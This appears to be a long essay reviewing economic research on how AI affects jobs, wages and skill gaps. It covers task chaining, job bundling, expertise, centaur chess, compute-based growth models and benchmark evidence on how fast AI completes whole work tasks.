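This can give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist spends 10 minutes requesting and checking each AI attempt, and AI gets the analysis and draft right 80 percent of the time. Fetching the data by hand takes 8 minutes. AI fetches it correctly 90 percent of the time, so using AI for that step alone would take about 11 minutes on average.

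| How the data gets fetched | Data scientist's expected time for all three steps |
|---|---|
| By hand | 8 + 10/0.8 = 20.5 minutes |
| By AI, with its own check | 10/0.9 + 10/0.8 = 23.6 minutes |
| By AI, as part of the chain | 10/(0.9 × 0.8) = 13.9 minutes |

The data scientist is quicker than AI at fetching data but should still leave it to AI, because fetching it by hand takes 8 minutes and including it in the chain adds only 1.4. This assumes that a longer chain takes no longer to check. But wrong data can produce a plausible report, so checking may take longer when AI also fetches the data. If a careful check of the whole chain takes more than about 15 minutes, the data scientist should fetch the data by hand.

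Jobs that are equally exposed to AI can therefore gain different amounts from it. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, every step takes 5 units of time by hand and 1 unit to manage with AI. AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps but succeeds at the hard half only one time in ten. With ten steps, the job takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy steps come first and can be managed together as a single chain. Demirer and colleagues expect lecturers to gain more from AI than tutors, because a lecturer prepares everything in one block while a tutor constantly switches between preparing and responding to the student.

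A small improvement in AI can also reorganise a whole production process. In another example, a short step that needs an expert and is hard for AI comes before a long step that needs little skill and is easy for AI. Let α be the probability that AI succeeds at a step of standard difficulty. As α rises from 0.25 to 0.77, AI helps only with the easy step, and the total cost drops slowly from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, the firm puts both steps in one chain under a low-skilled worker, and by α = 0.9 the cost is about 4. The expert loses the job when AI still gets the expert step right only about one time in five. This result assumes the low-skilled worker can spot the failures in the other four attempts, which seems unlikely for work that used to need an expert.

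Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on US occupations. They combined O*NET's tasks with the 2023 exposure ratings and records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. They also had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a likely order.

The first prediction, that the tasks people give to AI sit next to each other, holds. Unbroken runs of such tasks average 1.45 tasks, clearly longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. But an average that low means that more than half of the runs contain just one task.

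The second is that AI does less in jobs where the exposed tasks are scattered. The researchers measured scatter with an index that equals 1 when no two exposed tasks are next to each other and falls as more of them could be joined together. Among occupations with equal exposure, when the index was 0.1 higher, the share of tasks run by AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. This result is statistically significant only when the index includes tasks for which AI would need extra software. That version of the index also falls when a job has more exposed tasks, and the control for exposure leaves out the tasks that need software. Part of the difference may therefore come from how many tasks AI can do, whatever their order.

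The third test compares similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task before it, and likewise for the task after it. When the researchers compared only tasks of the same detailed type, the figures fell to 5 and 4 points respectively. They had too little data to control for both the type of task and the family of occupations, so some of the remaining difference may come from occupations in which people use AI for everything. Demirer and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and don't claim it shows cause and effect. The evidence supports a modest version of the theory, in which neighbouring tasks matter somewhat and the nature of the task matters more.

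### How firms redraw jobs

The bundles can change. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models firms that decide which tasks make up a job. The wage depends on the most expert task in the job, so a firm that gives an expert simple tasks pays an expert's wage for them. If it gives the simple tasks to someone else, whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what happened before. Firms draw the boundary between jobs by balancing the higher wages against this extra work.

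Suppose a case takes one hour of expert work at $100 an hour and two hours of simple work that a junior could do at $40 an hour. An expert who does everything costs $300. Splitting the work costs $180 plus the expert's time to catch up on what the junior did. If catching up takes an hour and a half, the total is $330, so the expert keeps the whole case. If an AI system summarises the junior's work and cuts the catching up to half an hour, splitting costs $230, and the firm hires a junior. The AI has changed who does the simple work without doing any of the original tasks. In Gans's model, too, AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs just by reducing the context lost between workers.

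When a machine does take over a task, the effect on the job depends on who can run the machine. If it has a standard interface that lets anyone enter the inputs and read the results, the remaining tasks split into separate jobs. If running it takes the worker's own knowledge of the case, a middle-level job can widen instead. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read images. The hospital could have its radiologists both advise other doctors and oversee the AI system, or it could leave the advice to a senior clinician and hire a specialist for the oversight. It could end up paying mainly for skills that hardly affected a radiologist's pay before.

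Firms may also merge jobs. Demirer and colleagues show that AI can make two steps more alike in the skill and time they need, so that one person can cheaply do what two specialists did. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in combined roles and in hires that firms avoid making. This fits the prediction that firms will merge jobs, although firms also have other reasons to hire less.

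These changes make it hard to measure how AI affects pay. Gans argued in an earlier version of the paper that a study can get even the direction of the effect wrong if it treats each job as the same set of tasks before and after AI. The changes also limit which jobs a strong bundle protects. In Gans's model, the top job can survive while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. For example, a law partner who needs to know every contract in a deal might review them with AI and stop using an associate. The associate would then lose the job even though the partner's bundle is as strong as before.

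### How long the links last

Links between tasks have delayed automation before. Inventors had mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s, when human operators connected calls by hand. But AT&T, where operators once made up more than half the workforce, began to automate their work only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2022), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*. Machines eventually took over the operators' work even though it was very hard to separate, since switching calls affected nearly every other part of the business. In another version of the study, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, they found that automation began only after the company had adapted itself and the technology to each other.

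AI could shorten such delays by doing some of the coordination itself. An agent can read the whole file, record every step and brief the next person, which would reduce the catching up that makes splitting a job expensive. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, points out that AI may lower coordination costs enough for splitting jobs to make sense. Garicano accepts this danger, and in his Princeton talk he called unbundling, more than automation, the real threat to workers. He argued that if coordination costs fall, AI takes more of the tasks and only "shells of jobs" remain, which many more people can do for less pay. Demirer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that AI does not change the cost of handing work from one worker to another. They treat that cost as the part of coordination that depends on unspoken and social knowledge, and add that jobs would become more specialised if AI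 lowered it.

Unpredictable demand and shared context are reasons to give all of a job's tasks to one performer, but that performer could be an AI system once it is good enough at every task. The Hangzhou company kept its human agents because switching between AI and people cost too much, but a system that could also handle the delicate calls would never need to switch. Demirer and colleagues expect something similar in tutoring, where AI helps little with separate steps but might eventually do the whole job. In the O-ring example, when machine quality reaches 1, the worker's task is no longer a bottleneck that limits the value of all the others, and the worker is worth only $20, the price of another machine.

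Liability is different, because a client or regulator may insist that a person be responsible, however good the AI is. Garicano thinks AI could in principle acquire the legal standing to take responsibility, but notes that the institutions that hold people to account, such as licensing and courts, took centuries to build. Until AI has something comparable, a person has to answer for the audit. That person needn't perform all of it, so one accountant could sign for work that several used to do.

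## The view that expertise decides who keeps the work

When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, fewer people can do the job if the remaining tasks are harder than the ones it took, and more people can if they are easier. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that this determines both who keeps the work and what it pays. On their account, even if a firm could split the job cheaply, Garicano's accountants may be safer than his clerks because the tasks left to accountants need knowledge that few people have.

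### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. By 2018, the average pay of accounting clerks had risen from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation, but their number had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, the average pay of inventory clerks fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million. Average pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter, so relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay rose roughly 11 percent and inventory clerks' pay fell roughly 30 percent.

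Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, who kept the difficult reconciliations. Inventory clerks lost tracking and price calculations to scanners and stock systems, which left them with counting and stocking shelves.

The model assumes that anyone who can do a task can also do every easier one, and that a worker must be able to do all of a job's tasks that machines don't do. A person can therefore hold the job only if they can do the hardest task left to people. The same task can require expertise relative to the rest of one job and be simple relative to the rest of another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but the skilled part of an editorial assistant's work, so automating it helps the professor and hurts the assistant.

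Suppose a job has one expert task and one simple task, and firms spend a total of $4,000 an hour on the people who do it. Only 100 people have the training for the expert task, so the wage is $40 an hour. Everyone else earns $16 an hour in work that needs no training. Software then makes the trained workers more productive, and sales grow enough for firms to spend $4,800 an hour on them.

| | Who can do the job | Wage | Jobs |
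|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 people | $40 | 100 |
| Software does the simple task | 100 people | $48 | 100 |
| Software does the expert task | Anyone | $16 | 300 |

In the last row, newcomers join until the wage falls to the $16 they could earn elsewhere. The original 100 workers lose 60 percent of their pay in a job that is growing fast.

The second row shows a weakness in the explanation. In the formal model, automating the simple task leaves the number of jobs unchanged, and employment falls only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. Yet almost a third of accounting clerks' jobs disappeared. Autor and Thompson suggest that harder work excludes less expert workers. They also acknowledge that firms may need only a limited amount of bookkeeping, so they needed fewer clerks as each clerk became more productive. They rule this out in their model by assuming that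 demand always responds strongly to price. If that assumption is wrong, experts can lose jobs even when AI takes over only the easy part of their work.

Automation can also lower the expertise a job requires and later raise it. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of Amazon's warehouses. Inventory systems removed most of the thinking from the work, and the company hired huge numbers of people to do the rest. Robots may now take over the simple physical tasks, which would leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

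### Measuring expertise

To test the theory on 303 US occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that didn't depend on pay or education, so they used the vocabulary of official task descriptions. Specialists invent words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do, so a rare word that appears mostly in one subject, such as "elasticity", suggests expert knowledge. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't suggest expertise because it appears in writing about almost anything.

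The score for a word is

100 − 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4),

where *U* is how often the word appears per million words, adjusted downwards if it appears in few subjects. "Luminance" scores 69.5 and "color" 39, because "color" is about a thousand times more common. The expertise of a task is the average over its words, and that of an occupation is the average over its tasks. Autor and Thompson corrected the scores with a list of words that most ten-year-olds know, since otherwise "mop" would count as fairly expert.

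The measure still gives some odd results. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much, and managers score too low because their task descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Even so, Autor and Thompson find that occupations with higher scores pay more, even among occupations whose workers have similar education.

They then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match reworded tasks, and calculated how each occupation's expertise changed as it lost and gained tasks. An increase in expertise of one standard deviation was associated with an 18 percent rise in pay. An increase that size is very large, since average expertise across the whole workforce rose by only about 0.03 standard deviations between 1980 and 2018. For an increase of 0.1 standard deviations, the estimates imply about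 2 percent more pay and 5 percent fewer jobs.

The number of tasks also matters. Occupations that lost a tenth of their tasks, with no change in expertise, had about 14 percent fewer jobs and 3 percent lower pay. Losing any tasks reduces employment, and losing the easy ones reduces it further. Changes in expertise alone account for only about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2 percent of the variation in employment growth, so they are a poor guide to what will happen to any particular job.

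To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Relative to other occupations, pay rose in those predicted to become more expert and fell in those predicted to become less expert. The corresponding result for employment appears only when they leave out four occupations that collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They exclude these because the model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, and these jobs kept very few. But losing nearly all of a job's tasks to machines is also what worries people most about AI.

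### Workers and the people they ask for help

In many firms, less experienced staff handle ordinary cases and pass hard ones to someone who knows more. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to Garicano's 2000 model of such firms. They find that AI's effect depends on whether it can only give advice or can also do the work itself.

Suppose a worker can solve half of all problems and an expert can solve 90 percent. Working alone, the worker produces 0.5 units a day and the expert produces 0.9. If answering a question takes the expert a quarter of a day, one expert can support eight workers, who each need help with half their problems. Together the nine produce 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 units a day, compared with 4.9 if everyone worked alone.

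Now suppose firms can rent any number of AI agents that also solve half the problems and can work on their own. Computing power is plentiful, so an agent rents for the 0.5 it could produce alone. If the expert was paying each worker 0.6, replacing all eight with agents raises the expert's income from 2.4 to 3.2. The workers now compete with the agents and have to get help from somebody who knows less than the expert. In the model, the most knowledgeable people gain from this kind of AI and the least knowledgeable lose.

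AI that can only advise has the opposite effect. Someone who can solve 20 percent of problems alone can solve 50 percent with the AI's help. The advice costs almost nothing, since the AI has no other use, so this person's income rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.5. If the same AI could also work alone, renting it would cost 0.5, so each of the five such workers it could advise would pay 0.1 and keep 0.4. Experts benefit less from advice-only AI because it competes with them as an adviser and can't do their routine work. A government that restricts AI to giving advice therefore gets more equality but lower total output.

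Once AI that works alone knows as much as human experts, the least knowledgeable people also gain, because they get good advice cheaply. The most knowledgeable still gain by handing the AI routine work. People whose knowledge is close to the AI's lose, including the weaker experts, who go back to routine work. Better AI can therefore move the losses from junior staff to experienced professionals.

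Ide and Talamàs use the model to reconcile two sets of findings. Experiments with AI assistants mostly find that weaker performers gain most, while firms tend to report that AI complements their skilled staff and replaces the less skilled. The first finding fits AI that advises workers, and the second fits basic AI that works alone. They also cite reports that junior analysts in investment banks have less contact with senior partners since AI took over work the two groups used to share, but one industry's experience is weak evidence for a model of the whole economy.

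Autor calls the model elegant but "profoundly reductive" and doubts its relevance. The model reduces knowledge to a single number and work to problems that a person either solves or doesn't. Real AI systems solve some problems that experts can't and fail at others that beginners find easy, so nobody can say exactly whose knowledge is "close to the AI's". The model also leaves out trust and legal responsibility. Part of this criticism applies to Autor and Thompson too, since they also rank all expertise on one scale. An advantage of their theory is that they tested it on four decades of pay and employment data.

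### How AI narrows skill gaps

The clearest evidence that AI reduces the expertise a task requires comes from an experiment in Argentina in late 2025. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a café. Participants had to study a short report with a chart and a table, work out what had gone wrong and reply with a solution. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that already had access to the report.

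Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a college-level course scored 0.548 standard deviations above people with less education. With AI, the gap was 0.139 and not statistically significant. Both groups scored higher with AI, the less educated by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.83. About 13 percent of the people who weren't given the assistant seem to have used AI anyway, so the true gains may be larger.

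The two groups used the assistant about equally, sending around three messages each. According to Autor, less educated participants more often pasted the AI's whole answer into their reply (70 percent, against 60). He adds that more educated participants gave more specific instructions, more often worked through the problem in a structured way (22 percent, against 14) and more often combined the AI's text with their own.

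So much pasting suggests that AI narrowed the gap largely by doing the part of the task that used to need education. When all participants then answered questions about the problem without AI, a gap of 0.200 remained among those who had been given the assistant. The less educated people in this group did slightly better than similar people who had never had it, so they had learned something. Cruces and colleagues found that heavy AI use led to good replies even when people put in little effort, but it led to much better answers afterwards only when they had also worked hard on the task.

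Earlier studies, including the ChatGPT writing experiment and the customer-support study, also found larger gains for weaker performers. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who started in the lower half improved by about 43 percent and those in the upper half by 17 percent. But Cruces and colleagues also cite studies that found the reverse. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mostly to experienced developers. Among small business owners in Kenya who received AI advice, the stronger ones did better and the weaker ones did worse. The results may differ because the Argentine task came with all the necessary information, while a business owner has to judge which advice suits the business and then carry it out.

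Even where AI narrows the gap, less educated workers may not get the higher pay. In Autor and Thompson's theory, when more people can do a task well, more of them apply for the work and its wage falls. Newcomers gain if the wage is still higher than they earned before, while the people already doing the work lose.

### Winners and losers in the same job

Workers in one occupation can also fare differently because they are good at different parts of it. Suppose two office clerks each spend half their time processing records and half dealing with customers. The first produces $40 an hour at records and $20 with customers, the second produces $20 at records and $40 with customers, and both earn $30. If AI takes over the records and both work only with customers, the first clerk's pay drops to $20 and the second's rises to $40. The first clerk may then leave for a job that pays $25. If someone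 as good with customers as the second clerk fills the vacancy, average pay in the occupation rises from $30 to $40, even though the first clerk earns less than before.

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) builds this view into a model of the US economy. Freund and Mann grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 types, had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type, and inferred people's skills from their wages and the jobs they chose. Then they simulated the automation of the tasks with the highest AI exposure scores. In the simulation, office and administrative workers who excel at processing information leave those jobs and lose pay, while those who are better at coordination or dealing with customers stay and gain. The largest gains go to people who move into these jobs after avoiding them because they were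 bad at the tasks AI now does.

These projections probably overstate the winners' gains. Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers don't push wages down as they do in Autor and Thompson's theory. The model is more useful for showing how a study that follows occupations could find rising pay in the most exposed ones and miss the people who had to leave.

### From chat assistants to agents

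The evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes mostly from chat assistants, which answer when a person asks and leave that person to use the answer. An agent can find the information, do the analysis and send the reply itself. The assistant had already done most of this work for the Argentine participants who pasted its whole answer, so an agent would have needed little from them.

An experiment that gives every participant a tool also can't show whether an employer would still hire them. In Ide and Talamàs's model, basic agents leave the least knowledgeable workers worse off because experts stop working with those workers. An experiment on people working alone couldn't detect that effect. A better test would let managers choose between hiring people and running agents, then compare pay and employment among workers with different levels of knowledge.

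The two theories give different reasons to doubt that agents will narrow gaps in pay. In Ide and Talamàs's theory, the effect on pay gaps depends on whether agents know about as much as junior staff or as much as experts. In Autor and Thompson's, it depends on which tasks agents leave to people. If agents take only the simple tasks, the remaining experts could earn more. If they take nearly all the tasks at once, the job may decline as the telephone operator's did. So few of the operator's tasks remained that it hardly mattered how much expertise they required.

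## The view that human-led work is a passing stage

Scarce abilities, strong bundles and expertise protect workers mostly because AI still does some necessary part of the work badly. People who hold the fourth view accept that AI and human work can complement each other today, but they expect this to end once AI can do that part well. Their usual example is chess, where teams of people and machines were the best players for a while but no longer are.

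### Centaur chess

In chess, a centaur is a person and a chess program playing as a team. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments let people and programs enter in any combination. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), an unsigned history, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. When their four programs differed on a move, the amateurs had them analyse it more deeply.

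Programs could already beat any human player by then, but people still improved the programs' play. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently came first, although the unsigned history credits one of the eight wins to a program playing alone.

By 2014, centaurs had only a small lead over programs playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported 96 games between them, of which the centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, a score of 55.7 percent. They moved first in 54 of the games, and without that advantage they would have scored about 54 percent, which could easily be luck. Against one private program on very powerful hardware, they won 4, lost 4 and drew 22. Because the hardware differed, that comparison doesn't isolate what the person adds, but an employer may face the same choice between a person with a good system and a better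 system alone.

A centaur still won that tournament. The unsigned history reports that at a similar event in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. But in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win.

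Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations suggest why the advantage disappeared. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. When the two programs were about equally strong, scoring 0.40 and 0.35 alone, the team scored 0.54 with a manager trained to judge which program's move to choose in each position. When Leela was much stronger, the team did no better than Leela alone.

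Some of Maia's moves in those games were still good. An "oracle" that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue found enough of them to beat Leela's score. Without that foresight, the managers couldn't tell which of Maia's moves to use. If office work is similar, people may stop improving on AI's work well before AI is better at every part of it.

Chess is easier for a program to learn than office work because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear result. A program can therefore learn from millions of games against itself. A consultant's client may not know what a good report looks like, and nobody can repeat the year with different advice to see whether it would have worked better. AI may therefore take longer to overtake people in such work, and employers may take longer to notice when it does.

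In a discussion of avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), one reader objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games like chess to all human work. The writer Gwern replied that the economist Tyler Cowen and the former world champion Garry Kasparov shouldn't have done so either when they presented centaurs, teams of a human and a computer, as a model for work. Both points are fair. Chess shows that a productive partnership can end, but it is a poor guide to whether or when others will. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in February 2026 that the centaur phase "may be very brief" in software engineering. Programming is one of the office tasks most like chess, because a computer can test much of the result.

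### What labour is worth once compute can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, including physical work by controlling machines, given enough computing power, or "compute". Compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing. Autor teaches the argument as a switch between two regimes.

In the first regime, some tasks still need people. With one group of workers, output is

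*Y* = *Q*^(1−α) × *L*^α,

where *Y* is output, *Q* is the amount of compute, *L* is the number of workers and α is the weight of the tasks that only people can do. As in the formula for economic complementarity, one more worker adds α × *Y*/*L* (the marginal product of labour), which grows with output.

In the second regime, compute can do those tasks as well, and output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + κ × *L*).

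Here *A* is the output from one more unit of compute, and κ is the compute needed to do one worker's work. One more worker adds *A* × κ, the value of the compute the worker saves. This amount stays the same however large the economy becomes.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and two equally important kinds of work. Machines do one kind and people do the other, so α = 0.5. If AI learns to do the work people do, replacing one worker takes 100 units of compute. Once compute is plentiful enough to use for both kinds, dividing it optimally gives *A* = 0.05, so a worker is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5.

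| Compute | Output if people are needed | Pay per worker | Output if AI can do everything | Pay per worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 2,500 | 5 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 50,500 | 5 | 1% |

In the first two rows, AI's new ability makes no difference because compute is too scarce to use on work that people already do. Beyond 10,000 units, AI starts working alongside people and pay stops rising. In the last row, output would fall by only 1 percent if all the workers stayed at home, whereas it would fall to zero if production still required them.

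The timing greatly affects workers' pay. If AI learns the human work while compute is scarce, pay rises gradually to 5 and stays there. If it learns the work only after compute has reached 1,000,000, pay drops from 50 to 5 at once. Restrepo shows that workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AI, since they could otherwise go back to producing without it. But the comparison is with an economy that has no compute, so it doesn't rule out the drop from 50 to 5. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if people must compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources they need, such as land.

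Many economists would object that people should keep the tasks at which they have a comparative advantage, meaning those where their disadvantage relative to AI is smallest. Restrepo replies that people can't remain the only ones doing those tasks if growth depends on them. The number of people is fixed, so human output of these tasks stays the same while everything else expands. Eventually, additional output becomes valuable enough to justify using compute to produce it. People can continue to do the work, but AI does more and more of it alongside them.

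Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" if the economy can grow without it. Bottleneck work, a broader category here than a bottleneck task within one job, might include energy production, science and decision-making. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though not always alone. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good because the compute is worth more elsewhere, but its pay can't rise above the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. On this view, the economy's dependence on people is temporary, but many people may keep their tasks.

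The model describes a distant limit and gives no date for it. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. By those estimates, those computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers is already out of date, and AI may need far less computation than a brain for a given task, so these figures are little help in predicting when pay would stop rising.

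### The reply from weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the tasks machines do worst will hold back the economy for a long time. They call these tasks weak links, an idea they take from Kremer's O-ring model. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so even a huge amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

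Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, while the amount of every other task stayed the same. Output would rise by the factor

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Only the tasks that have not been perfected still limit production. Software is about 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), so with σ = 0.5 the factor is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP.

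| σ | Gain from perfecting software (*s* = 2%) | Gain from perfecting cognitive work (*s* = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

They prefer σ = 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The history of computers also suggests a low σ. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent.

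The formula leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI perfects. If AI did all cognitive work, many of those people would move into the remaining jobs and produce more there, so output would rise by more than the table shows. They would also compete with the people already in those jobs, which could hold down pay.

Over longer periods, the set of automated tasks grows. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67 percent of tasks in US business in 1950 and 19 percent in 2023, while labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 percent. A shrinking set of tasks can therefore still earn people most of the income. Jones and Tonetti got the task figures by asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". They also estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation has been half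 as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

If some tasks permanently need people, labour's share of income eventually rises towards one, because machines make everything else so abundant that it costs almost nothing and nearly all spending goes on the human tasks. For example, suppose machines became infinitely productive at all but 5 percent of tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, output would rise about 3.6 times and then grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining 5 percent. If machines can also do those tasks, labour's share falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model.

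Economic growth may not show for a long time whether some tasks will always need people. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on the past performance of US business, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same either way. In a second simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, and growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by then because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. How soon it comes depends partly on how quickly AI is getting better at completing whole tasks, which researchers can measure directly.

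### Does any valuable task permanently need a person?

Restrepo assumes that no task permanently needs a person, while Jones and Tonetti leave the question open. Weak links alone don't answer it, because a low σ makes the last human tasks very valuable but doesn't stop AI from learning them. The more valuable a task becomes, the more a firm gains by automating it.

Jones and Tonetti list work that is likely to stay with people, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. They expect people to do such work for at least several decades, which is a long time for a worker but isn't permanent. Only the negotiation is typical office work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix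 to invert. That describes how people use computers now and gives no reason why AI couldn't learn to make the choice.

People may also keep a task that AI can do, and the reason they keep it affects what they earn.

| Why a person still does the task | Pay as the economy grows |
|---|---|
| AI can't do it, and growth depends on it | Rises with output |
| AI could do it, but the compute is worth more elsewhere | Stops at the cost of that compute |
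| AI could do it, but customers or the law insist on a person | Depends on how much people spend on it as they get richer |

Restrepo's model mostly leaves out the last case. He accepts that a therapist's human touch may be impossible to copy, but argues that enough compute could make up for it with a tireless, always available system that has perfect knowledge of the patient. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure or a correct tax return.

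The view is much less persuasive where the person is part of what customers pay for. In *The New Atlantis*, Wilkenfeld describes chess fans watching Magnus Carlsen win the human world championship in London while far stronger programs played each other online. More compute would improve the programs' play, but their games would still not be contests between people.

Such preferences could keep labour valuable even after AI can do everything. If people always spent a fifth of their income on work they wanted a person to do, those workers would keep a fifth of all income however rich the economy became. If people wanted only a fixed amount of such work and wouldn't pay more for it as they got richer, its share of income would shrink towards zero. A law that reserves work for people could have similar effects, but legislators can repeal it.

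## How fast AI takes over whole tasks

The view that human-led work is a passing stage depends on how soon AI can finish office tasks without a person. Researchers test this by giving AI a work task and asking people whether they would accept the result. How often they accept it depends heavily on the task. In two sets of results from July 2026, people accepted 60 percent of the work in one test and at most 16 percent in the other, even though the first test used older models.

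### Text tasks rated by workers

The broadest test is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT research group FutureTech. It covers 6,648 O*NET tasks that involve text and that, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could speed up by at least a tenth. The team wrote up to two concrete examples of each task, had five of 41 language models answer each example, and collected more than 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work.

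Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A score of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing, 7 meant it was good enough to use unchanged, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Overall, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Mertens and colleagues describe the share scoring at least 7 as roughly half to three-quarters of tasks, depending on the model and the task.

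Success rates varied less between kinds of work than you would expect from a list of scarce human abilities. Legal tasks had the lowest rate of usable answers (49.8 percent), and installation and repair tasks had the highest (69 percent). Community and social service tasks, which would seem to need empathy, had a higher rate (61.5 percent) than computing tasks (55.6 percent). But the test covers only work that a model can do in writing, such as a social worker's case notes, and not visits to families.

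The models were also improving quickly. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models gave usable answers 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70 percent of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. But even at the end of that period, the best models reached 80 percent usable answers only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

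If this pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to produce usable answers for 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They project work at least as good as an average worker's on 85 to 96 percent of tasks, and better work than that on 78 to 91 percent. The April version of the paper had projected 80 to 95 percent usable answers by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). Mertens and colleagues treat the new projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Even at a 90 percent success rate, someone would still have to find the one answer in ten that isn't usable.

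### Task length and time horizons

When a task took a person ten times as long, the share of usable answers dropped by only about 6.6 percentage points. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found a much steeper drop. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Both groups fitted the same kind of curve:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₁₀ *T*,

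where *p* is the probability of success, *T* is the time a person needs, and *a* measures how good the model is. The slope *b* is 0.27 in the MIT data and 1.08 in METR's. Suppose a model succeeds at 60 percent of one-hour tasks:

| Time the task takes a person | Success with the MIT slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

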